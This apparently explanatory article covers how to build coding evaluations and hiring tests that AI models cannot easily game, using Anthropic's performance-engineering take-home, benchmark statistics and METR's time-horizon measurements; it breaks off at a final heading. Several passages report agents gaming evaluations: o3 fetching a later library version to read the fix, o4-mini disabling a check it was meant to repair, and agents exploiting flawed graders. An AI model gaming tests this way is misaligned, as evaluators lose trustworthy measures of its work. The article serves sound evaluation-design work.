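# Designing coding and technical evaluations that resist gaming by AI models

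## What a technical evaluation consists of and how a model can game it

A technical evaluation sets a coding or engineering task, collects an attempt at it and grades the attempt. Employers use these evaluations to choose engineers, and AI developers, academics and government institutes use them to compare language models, usually through a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that everyone runs in the same way. Many models now work as agents, which take a long series of steps with tools such as a file editor and a shell (a command line) and determine when the job is done. An agent that can read files, run programs and perhaps search the internet has many ways to reach a passing score. Some of them don't require the skill that the evaluation should measure, and passing without that skill is called gaming.

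### One small task, taken apart

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses as its example of a coding evaluation a login bug that lets in anyone who leaves the password blank. Such a bug can arise when a website's login function rejects a password only if it is both non-empty and wrong.

The *task* is a single problem with defined inputs and a rule for success. Here the inputs are the website's code and a short description of the bug, and the rule might be that an empty password must fail while correct passwords keep working. A *trial* is one attempt at the task by a model or a person. A *grader* scores the trial. In Anthropic's version, the grader is two test programs that try to log in, one with an empty password and one with no password, and the repair passes only if the website refuses both. A grader can also be a language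 model that judges the code against a written rubric, or an engineer who reads it. Benchmarks of real bugs usually rerun older tests as well. Without them, an agent could pass the login task by making the website refuse everyone. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects, a repair passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

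The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The *outcome* is the final state, in this case the code as it stands when the agent stops. The two can disagree. For example, an agent may say at the end that it fixed the vulnerability when the code still accepts blank passwords. Testing the outcome catches this, but it doesn't catch an agent that copied the fix from somewhere, which only the transcript would show.

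The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up tasks, runs trials and collects grades. For the login bug, it would copy the website's code into a clean environment, start the agent, run the tests and store the result. The *scaffold* is the software that lets the model act as an agent, by passing its requests to the editor and the shell and returning their output to the model. A score therefore measures the combined performance of the model and the scaffold.

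### Repeated trials: pass@k and pass^k

The same model can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next, so evaluators run several and report the pass rate, the share of trials that the grader accepts. Let p be the chance that one trial succeeds, and suppose the trials are independent. All k trials fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

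and the chance that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

If an agent repairs the login bug in 75% of trials, the chance that at least one of three trials succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, about 42%. With ten trials, pass@10 is above 99.99% and pass^10 is below 6%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a developer who can check several candidate repairs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service in retail and air travel, introduced pass^k because a customer gets only one conversation and needs it to go right.

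In practice p is unknown, so the evaluator runs n trials, counts c successes, and considers every possible group of k trials among the n. The share of groups in which all trials passed, C(c, k) / C(n, k), estimates pass^k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The share with at least one pass, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), estimates pass@k. With 15 successes in 20 trials and k = 3, pass^k is estimated at about 40% and pass@k at about 99%.

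For a whole benchmark, the evaluator has to compute metrics such as pass^3 (the chance that all three trials of a task pass) for each task and then average them. If an agent always passes one task and passes another half the time, its average pass rate is 75%. Its pass^3 is the average of 100% and 12.5%, about 56%, whereas cubing the average pass rate would wrongly give 42%. The formulas for these metrics also assume that trials are independent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (the log of code changes) left by previous trials, and the formulas no longer apply once one trial can learn from another.

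Models can rank differently depending on the metric. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.60% in all 20 trials. Claude Opus 5 led on pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 trials, with 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth by single-trial pass rate and second by pass^20. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between pass@1 (success in a single trial) and pass@k (at least one success in k trials) as a sign of solutions that a model can produce but doesn't produce consistently. That interpretation assumes the graders are sound, because one lucky pass through a flaw in the tests is enough for a model to get credit for a task under pass@20.

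### Why the score is only a stand-in

Nobody can observe debugging skill directly, so evaluations use a score as a proxy. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, give the standard example of confusing the two, in which people claim that a model has mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. A score usually tracks the skill as long as nobody is trying hard to raise it. But when developers train on similar problems or publish only their best results, or when an agent retries until the tests pass, some of that effort raises the score without improving the skill. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law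 to benchmarks, arguing that under pressure the score increasingly measures the optimization itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that if extreme errors in the score are common enough relative to extreme values of the real goal, the correlation between score and goal vanishes among the highest scores or even turns negative, so that pushing the score further makes the real result worse.

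*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions a benchmark must meet for its scores to reflect skill. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill. *Outcome validity* means that a pass from the grader shows that the agent solved the task. τ-bench fell short on task validity because some of its airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response was to leave the booking alone. An agent that returned nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent that ran on GPT-4o. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

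*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a coding agent's test scores can overstate its skill. It gave agents 30 programming jobs, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding any requirement. For example, if the visible tests for a database checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, a hidden test did both in a single query. Every frontier agent came close to a full score on the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size was a coarse predictor (R² = 0.21). More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking,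 which seems too strong, since an agent that built each feature without trying to game the tests but combined them badly would show the same gap. The cause makes little difference to a developer who sees only the visible tests, because their scores overstate how well the program works in either case.

### Three routes to an undeserved pass

A model can recall the answer. If the login bug comes from a public project, its maintainers probably fixed it long ago, and the fix may be in the model's training data. The model can then reproduce it without diagnosing the bug. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model in its analysis could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. A model can also look up the answer during the trial, which works even on problems newer than the model. The Center for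 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models at the US standards agency NIST, searched its old transcripts for cases of this. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes OpenAI's o3 downloading a later version of the library it was supposed to fix and reading the solution there.

A model can also apply a familiar technique to a test that was meant to require fresh reasoning. It may never have seen a particular bug, but it has seen thousands like it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three school maths problems of some type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to reason through the next problem, while the second can rely on something like muscle memory. Tristan Hume, who leads performance work at Anthropic, describes a similar case in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*,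 involving a hiring problem about rearranging data on a chip. Hume had found the solution from first principles, but Claude Opus 4.5 could draw on the experience of engineers who had struggled with the same problem on many platforms.

Keeping the test questions secret helps less against overfitting than against recall. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe their benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, which has a private test set. They think models now overfit to it because the private puzzles resemble the public ones. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour scheme in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned the colours. They don't know how much this helped the model.

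Using a familiar technique isn't cheating. The model breaks no rule, the code works, and experienced engineers do the same thing all day. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reserves the word "cheating" for shortcuts that go outside the task's scope or that its rules forbid. But even without cheating, a test can fail to serve its purpose, depending on what the evaluator wants to conclude. A pass supports the claim that an agent can repair common login bugs, because knowing the common repair is the skill in question. The same pass is almost no evidence that the agent can reason its way through a kind of security flaw it has never met. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the general point that, with enough prior knowledge or training data, a developer can produce skill at any task known in advance without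 producing the ability to deal with new ones.

A model can also recall a published answer without breaking the task's rules. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The task text identified a publicly documented optimum with 60 comparisons. The agent's transcript showed no sign of a search. It wrote out the published construction and received full credit.

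The remaining way to game an evaluation is to exploit the grader. If both login tests use an account named "alice", an agent can pass them by adding a line that refuses blank passwords for alice only, even though every other account still accepts them. NIST describes a similar real case, in which OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause of a built-in check failing under certain conditions but disabled the check instead. Grader flaws range from tests that cover too few cases to scoring files that the agent can edit.

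Successful exploits are much more common on some benchmarks than on others. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that grader gaming produced a successful solution in at least 0.2% of CAISI's logs on SWE-bench Verified and at least 4.8% on an internal set of hacking tasks. Those logs come from models from 2025 and earlier. They define cheating in terms of the gap between what a task should measure and how it was built. NIST's *Background* adds that the evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. An evaluator can therefore throw out a bad measurement without first working out what happened inside the model.

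### Ranking people and ranking models

A hiring test and a model benchmark can use the same task, but they stop working at different points.

An employer wants to know what an applicant can add to a model's work. Applicants may use AI, either because the employer allows it, as Anthropic does on its take-home test for performance engineers, or because nobody can stop them. The test still works as long as a good engineer with a model scores higher than the model alone. Once the model alone matches the best people, an applicant who just pastes in the task will score as high as the strongest engineer in the pool, and the score no longer depends on the applicant. This happens even when the model solves the task honestly.

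A test for ranking models only needs to separate their scores, regardless of how people would perform on it. It fails when all models score alike, usually because of saturation, where strong models pass every solvable task. Scores can also cluster at zero. In that case, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first, because when a frontier model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is most often broken.

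If two models both beat every applicant on a problem by different margins, the problem can still be used to rank the models, but it is useless for hiring. An employer needs a problem that capable people can solve in the time allowed and that the best available model can't solve on its own.

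## A hiring test for engineers and the models that beat it

Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers worked well at first but stopped working within two years. Performance engineers make programs run faster on given hardware, and in late 2023 the company had too few of them for the computing clusters it was about to start using. Hume asked on Twitter for people to get in touch, received more promising replies than the normal interviews could handle, and spent two weeks writing a test to find the strongest candidates. Candidates began taking it in early 2024. In January 2026 Hume published a history of the test, including how Claude beat its first two versions.

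### Design goals

Candidates worked at home for up to four hours. Hume preferred this to a live interview because engineers rarely face deadlines of less than an hour and don't normally work with someone watching. Performance work also requires understanding unfamiliar systems and building debugging tools, and a 50-minute interview leaves little time for either.

The problem had to resemble the real job. It also had to offer many chances to show skill, because luck matters too much when the result depends on a single insight. Hume wanted a wide spread of scores and a problem deep enough that even strong candidates wouldn't finish. The test required no narrow expertise, on the theory that people with good fundamentals can learn the specifics at work. For instance, most performance engineers hadn't yet worked on deep learning, so Hume kept it out of the problem.

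Candidates could use AI on this test, which was an explicit exception to Anthropic's usual rule. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to do take-homes without Claude unless the company indicates otherwise. The test's design depended on Hume's assumption that models struggle to solve long problems completely. Under that assumption, candidates could use the tools they would have on the job and still need skill of their own.

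### The simulated chip

Hume wrote a Python program that simulates an imaginary accelerator, a chip for heavy numerical work, with features similar to those of Google's TPUs. The programmer has to move numbers between the main memory and a scratchpad, a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units that holds 1,536 numbers. On an ordinary processor, the hardware manages this kind of memory. The chip's vector instructions apply one operation to eight numbers at once. It also has separate units for loading, arithmetic and storing, which can all work in the same clock cycle if the programmer packs operations for each of them into one instruction.

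Suppose a program has to load 16 numbers, multiply each by a constant and store the results, and that every operation takes one cycle. One number at a time, this takes 16 × 3 = 48 cycles. With vectors of eight, there are only two groups to process, A and B, and the job takes 2 × 3 = 6 cycles. If the three units overlap, it takes 4:

| Cycle | Load unit | Multiply unit | Store unit |
|---|---|---|---|
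| 1 | A | | |
| 2 | B | A | |
| 3 | | B | A |
| 4 | | | B |

The simulator allows more operations per cycle than this example. Documentation on Mintlify for the version that Anthropic later made public lists two loads, two stores, six vector operations and twelve single-number operations per cycle. The chip could therefore process A and B side by side and finish in 3 cycles, ignoring the work of computing addresses. It couldn't finish sooner, because each number has to go through three operations in order, and a result only becomes available at the end of a cycle.

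### The task and its score

The task is to move many items through a binary tree, in which each node branches into two. Mintlify's *Welcome to the Performance Challenge* explains that the program reads the number stored at an item's current node and mixes it with the item's own value using a hash function, which scrambles the bits in a fixed way. The item goes one way if the result is even and the other way if it is odd. An item that runs off the bottom of the tree returns to the top. According to Mintlify, the standard run moves 256 items 16 steps each through a tree of height 10.

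The items don't depend on each other, so the program can process many at once. But eight items in the same vector may need to branch in different directions. The program can't jump to separate code for each one, so it has to calculate each item's next position with arithmetic.

The score is the number of clock cycles the program takes, and lower is better. Because the simulator counts the cycles, the score doesn't depend on the speed of the candidate's laptop or a reviewer's taste. The starting program in the public version does everything one step after another and takes 147,734 cycles, or about 36 for each of the 4,096 item-steps. Version 1 of the test started close to that number, according to the notes Anthropic (2026) published with the code.

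In version 1, candidates first had to find a bug, which tested whether they could build a debugging tool. They then spread the work over several processor cores as a warm-up, and chose whether to work on vectors or instruction packing next. Each step lowers the cycle count on its own, so the test could separate weak, middling and strong candidates. Someone who missed one step could still do well on others.

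### What the test achieved

About 1,000 candidates completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers, including most of its current performance team. One person in the first batch scored far above everyone else. This engineer started in early February 2024, immediately began speeding up code, and found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best performers came straight from undergraduate degrees, so the test seems to have measured ability that wasn't evident from their CVs.

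This is the company's own account, and Hume doesn't report how closely scores correlated with later job performance or how many high scorers turned out to be poor hires. One excellent hire is encouraging but could have been luck.

General research on hiring gives the format some support. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) describes a widely cited meta-analysis that ranked work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, among the best predictors of job performance. Later research lowered those estimates substantially because earlier studies had overcorrected for range restriction. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, who mostly scored well, and this narrow range makes a test look less predictive than it is. Anthropic would face the same difficulty if it tried to validate its test, since it can't know how the hundreds of people it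 turned away would have done.

### How Claude caught up

By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole test to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which produced a faster program than almost any human had within the four hours. The test could still identify the few people who beat Opus 4. Below that level, a score was weak evidence of the applicant's ability, because anyone could submit Claude's program.

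The problem had far more depth than anyone could explore in four hours, so Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started version 2 of the test there. Candidates received a cleaner program that already ran in 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the public version's starting code. Hume added new features to the chip to give the problem more depth. Hume also removed the multiple cores, because Claude had already solved that part and it slowed each test run without revealing much about candidates.

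Version 2 cut the time limit from four hours to two for a reason unrelated to AI. Candidates had trouble finding a free four-hour block, which delayed applications by weeks. Version 2 also put more weight on clever insights and less on debugging and the amount of code. That change seems to conflict with the original goal of leaving little to chance, since a candidate can make steady progress on debugging but may not have the right idea within two hours.

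An easy way to make a test harder is to start it where a model gets stuck, but this only guarantees that the test is hard for that model. Version 2 lasted several months.

Hume then watched a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 work on it for two hours. Claude removed the initial bottlenecks, made all the common small optimizations, and reached the passing score in less than an hour. Then it concluded that memory speed made further progress impossible, and stopped. Most people who take the test reach the same conclusion.

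The apparent limit can be beaten, though Hume doesn't reveal how. The published size of the task suggests what kind of limit it might be. A program that looks up a tree node separately for every item at every step needs 4,096 lookups. The chip can do two loads per cycle, and vector loads don't help because they fetch only neighbouring numbers, while the items are scattered over the tree. This program therefore needs at least 2,048 cycles. A faster program has to avoid some of the lookups, for example by keeping the top of the tree in the scratchpad, since many items share the few nodes there.

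Hume told Claude what cycle count was achievable, but not how to reach it. Claude thought for a while and found the trick. By the end of the two hours, its score matched the best any human had achieved in that time, and that person had relied heavily on Claude 4. Anthropic reports that an informal session reached 1,790 cycles, well below 2,048, and roughly matched the human record.

The hint makes this session weak evidence of what Opus 4.5 could do without help. Hume also ran the model in a more rigorous internal setup and confirmed that it could beat humans in two hours, but doesn't say whether those runs included a hint. The hint hardly matters for a hiring test, which can't rely on the model giving up early to stay hard. An applicant who suspects that Claude has done so can tell it to aim for a lower number, without understanding the chip.

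Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 still got clearly different scores on the test, so it remained usable for ranking models.

### Should employers ban AI?

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume mentions that a ban would be hard to enforce, but the more basic objection was that people still play a vital role in Anthropic's work, where they have AI available, so they should also be able to distinguish themselves on a test that allows it.

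Employers can't easily enforce a ban on AI in a take-home test. Once Claude matches the best humans, such a ban favors dishonest applicants, who can submit Claude's program while honest applicants submit their own.

A ban on AI is much easier to defend in a live interview. Hume's team still uses a live question from 2023 that Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between them. The question can still be informative because Anthropic doesn't normally allow AI in live interviews. Other employers are also moving towards live or supervised tests. TechSpot (2026), in *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them*, cites an October 2026 ZipRecruiter survey of 1,500 employers. In the information sector, 62.5% required formal skills tests from applicants, and around 70% had moved these tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. Mahmoud, Sharma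 and colleagues (2026), in *Four Years of GenAI*, found a similar shift towards live assessment among 24 hiring professionals, a very small sample.

The most detailed case for a ban is an engineer's blog post, dein.fr's *Interviewing in the age of AI*. It distinguishes foundational skills, such as reasoning and deep expertise, which take years to build, from instrumental skills, such as writing prompts, which people can learn quickly. It argues that employers should hire for the foundational skills, and that AI hides them because an interviewer can't tell the applicant's thinking from the model's. It also argues that most companies don't have the resources to keep writing questions that beat the latest model, and uses Hume's test as an example of fighting the AI instead of assessing the candidates. For take-home tests, it recommends a live follow-up in which applicants explain their choices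 and adapt their program to new requirements. The author admits to having no data, but argues that a proper experiment would be almost impossible and that most interview design rests on abstract reasoning anyway.

Live interviews have drawbacks too. Romaniuk cites experiments in which being watched while coding substantially increased people's stress and lowered their performance. Hume valued the take-home most for giving candidates time to understand a system and build tools for it, but a short live session doesn't allow that time.

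The disagreement is largely about whether coding without AI still predicts how well someone will do the job. Rieseberg (2026), a hiring manager at Anthropic, says in *Hunger beats tenure* that it no longer does. Rieseberg stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026, saying that small coding challenges no longer predicted performance and that the team's most effective people succeed regardless of how good they are at them. If that is right, even an interview with a perfectly enforced ban on AI would measure the wrong skill. However, the evidence is one manager's impression of their own teams, and TechSpot notes that the change applies only to Rieseberg's team and that there is no settled replacement yet.

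Companies outside Anthropic have also reached different answers. Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that the design company Canva expects engineering candidates to use AI in technical interviews because its own engineers do. The trading firm Jane Street is more cautious. It says in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* (November 2026) that most rounds will remain traditional coding interviews without AI, while some student candidates try new rounds on software design, checking code and producing code with a model. A mix like this lets an employer see both kinds of skill but requires more interviews.

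### Should people have to beat the model?

Other colleagues suggested allowing AI but requiring applicants to do substantially better than Claude Code does alone. This is appealing because it needs no enforcement and comes close to measuring what the applicant adds to the model.

Hume was concerned about Claude's speed. People typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, and by then Claude has already made many of the improvements. Someone trying to steer it would always be working out what it had already done, so the best strategy might be just to watch.

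Research on people working with AI gives this concern some support. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a large meta-analysis, found that people with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by about a third of a standard deviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) uses an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments to show that working together helped when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person to a stronger AI made the result worse than the AI's own. Most of the systems in that earlier meta-analysis predate generative AI.

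*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own and GPT-4o answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself. However, these people had much more room to improve on GPT-4o's work than a performance engineer has to improve on Opus 4.5's, and answering questions is very different from steering an agent through two hours of optimization.

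All of these results are averages, while a hiring test is meant to find exceptional people. The requirement could work even if most applicants made Claude's result worse, as long as the best ones reliably improved it. To do so, they need enough time to understand the problem. Anthropic's public challenge has no time limit, and its goal is to beat Claude's best score at the launch of Opus 4.5.

A threshold also has to account for variation in Claude's score between sessions, because an applicant could run several at once and submit the best result. If one session in five beats the threshold, an applicant who runs five has about a 67% chance that at least one will (pass@5). The employer would have to set the threshold based on the best of many sessions, which would make it even harder for a person to reach in two hours.

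Hume rejected both proposals and looked for a new problem, but worried that Opus 4.5 would solve that one too, or that it would be too hard for any human to finish in the time. Opus 4.5 did solve the first attempt, the problem about rearranging data on a chip. For the next attempt, Hume gave up much of the resemblance to real work and used unusual programming puzzles.

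## Fixed time limits

Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score on Anthropic's take-home within the two-hour limit. Hume wrote in January 2026 that people still beat it when time was unlimited. Giving everyone longer may not fix the test, however, because people and models do different amounts of work in two hours, and models have become much better at the same problem since January.

### What the clock measures

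People need about an hour to read the problem. If that was also true under the old four-hour limit, cutting the limit to two hours reduced their working time from three hours to one. Claude starts improving the program almost immediately, so it lost only about half of its working time.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a set of measurements from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Agents take fewer actions because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

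An applicant who runs twenty agents in parallel during a two-hour test gets forty hours of work from them. The amount of work done within the time limit then depends on how much the applicant can pay and how fast the provider's servers respond. METR doesn't publish agents' working times because they vary so much between providers and setups.

### The public challenge

Anthropic published six results from Claude along with the public challenge. Some came from an internal harness for test-time compute, the computation a model spends while working on a task. The last four runs in this table are later ones added by *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, from the investment firm Paradigm, which now hosts a leaderboard for the challenge. Fewer cycles are better.

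| Model | Effort | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours, one attempt | 1,990 |
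| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours, repeated attempts | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours, one attempt | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours, one attempt | 999 |

Opus 4.5 improved slowly with more time, saving 92 cycles, about 6%, when its run went from 2 hours to 11.5. The improved harness, the software around the model, then saved another 124 cycles, so it helped at least as much as the extra time. A better model helped more than either. Fable 5 reached 999 cycles in four hours, less than half of the 2,048 that a program needs if it looks up every tree node separately. It also had more to improve, because the public version starts from the slow original program, while Anthropic's own runs, according to Mintlify, started from the faster one in version 2.

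Paradigm warns that its reference runs are single data points and that a repeat may give a different result. The 15-cycle gap between Opus 4.8 and the best Opus 4.5 run is therefore too small to show a real difference. The 364-cycle gap between Fable 5 and that same Opus 4.5 run is much harder to attribute to chance.

Hume's claim that people still win with unlimited time was about the models of January 2026, and the published figures don't support extending it to Fable 5. In January, the fastest program that any person had submitted was substantially better than Claude's best, but Hume didn't publish the number. One engineer reported in an online discussion that they had reached 1,112 cycles after a week of evenings, working mostly by hand. Fable 5 beat that in an afternoon, but whether it also beat Anthropic's best human submission isn't public. A top entry on Paradigm's leaderboard wouldn't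 settle the question either, because the submission rules don't forbid AI and a model may have written most of a program that a person submits.

### RE-Bench and the crossing curves

Better evidence than one company's hiring test suggests that people overtake models when given more time, but that evidence is old. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, 2024) tested this directly with seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as speeding up GPU code or predicting how a model's performance changes with size. Each problem came with a working but poor solution and a scoring program. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts and compared them with agents built on models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

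The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when the time limit was two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent at 32 hours. The agents led early because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time.

In METR's 32-hour comparison, the human score is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different people, and the agents' score is the best of many shorter attempts totaling 32 hours. One person who could build on their own work for 32 hours might have done better than the best of four people who each started from scratch.

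An eight-hour test is no longer safe, although an employer in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that it was. When METR (2026) checked its later measurements in March, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored so well on RE-Bench that leaving out the publicly available tasks, which include RE-Bench, reduced the model's overall result by 40%. METR thought the high scores looked legitimate.

### Time horizons

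METR's main measurements no longer put people and models on the same clock. They use human time only to describe how hard a task is. Professionals with about five years of experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes a type of average (the geometric mean) of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's passes and failures. The curve assumes that, if a task takes people t hours,

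odds of success = (h / t)^b

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has even odds on a 12-hour task. On a 3-hour task its odds are 4 to 1, an 80% chance.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours or that it has a 50% chance of passing every 12-hour task. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results across trials on the rest.

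Models soon became too capable for the tasks to measure them well. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February, METR was calling even the larger suite nearly saturated. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks and to their human times, which are more often guesses than measurements. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had just measured at least 16 hours, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

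Because there are so few long tasks, small decisions in the analysis change the result a lot. METR estimated in March that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. Cheating has a similar effect, because an agent that exploits the grader on a few long tasks gets credit at lengths where there is little other data. METR reported in June 2026 that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted trials with cheating.

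Two independent analyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is sound, but that a statement like "this model has a 20-hour horizon" deserves little trust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time by ten.

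*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) replaced METR's old measurements on November 20. The new suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The suite's tasks are therefore long enough again to measure a current model. At that rate, however, models that can do a week's work in November would be followed by models that can do a month's work by the next summer, and METR would need to find or estimate human times for tasks of that length.

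METR already relies on other evidence for the strongest models. Its September observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, rest mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. The task is named after a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Unlike on a pass-or-fail task, scores can keep improving, so the task can still measure strong models.

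Work can also be hard for reasons other than its length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success at these tasks depends on judgment, so a longer time limit may not help models much.

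### Memory, processors and timeouts

Memory limits, like time limits, can end a trial early. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from early 2026, measured their effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent does through a shell. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six settings, ranging from one that shut down any trial that went over the recommended memory, even for a moment, to one with no cap. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

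This increase had two causes. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended resources, the share of trials that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the pass rate hardly changed, since most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, these errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the pass rate rose by almost 4 because agents were now solving tasks with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science libraries. Under the strict limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, whereas a model that does the maths with Python's standard library does not. Both approaches are reasonable, so which model scores better depends on the memory limit.

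The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic suggests doubting any lead of less than 3 points until the setups are known to match. It names time limits as another influence but didn't measure their effect. It also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic. Slower responses would matter most to an agent that is running out of time.

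Other evidence on timeouts is harder to interpret because other things changed at the same time. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, and some of the largest gains came on tasks whose resources had been unsuitable. Snorkel AI lists a gain of 12.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, but the revision also corrected unclear tasks and outdated software, so the share of that gain due to resources is unknown. Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely or never reach the limit, although Sonnet 5 sometimes does. At that length, the timeout mainly stops runaway trials and has little influence on the ranking.

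### Alternatives to one limit

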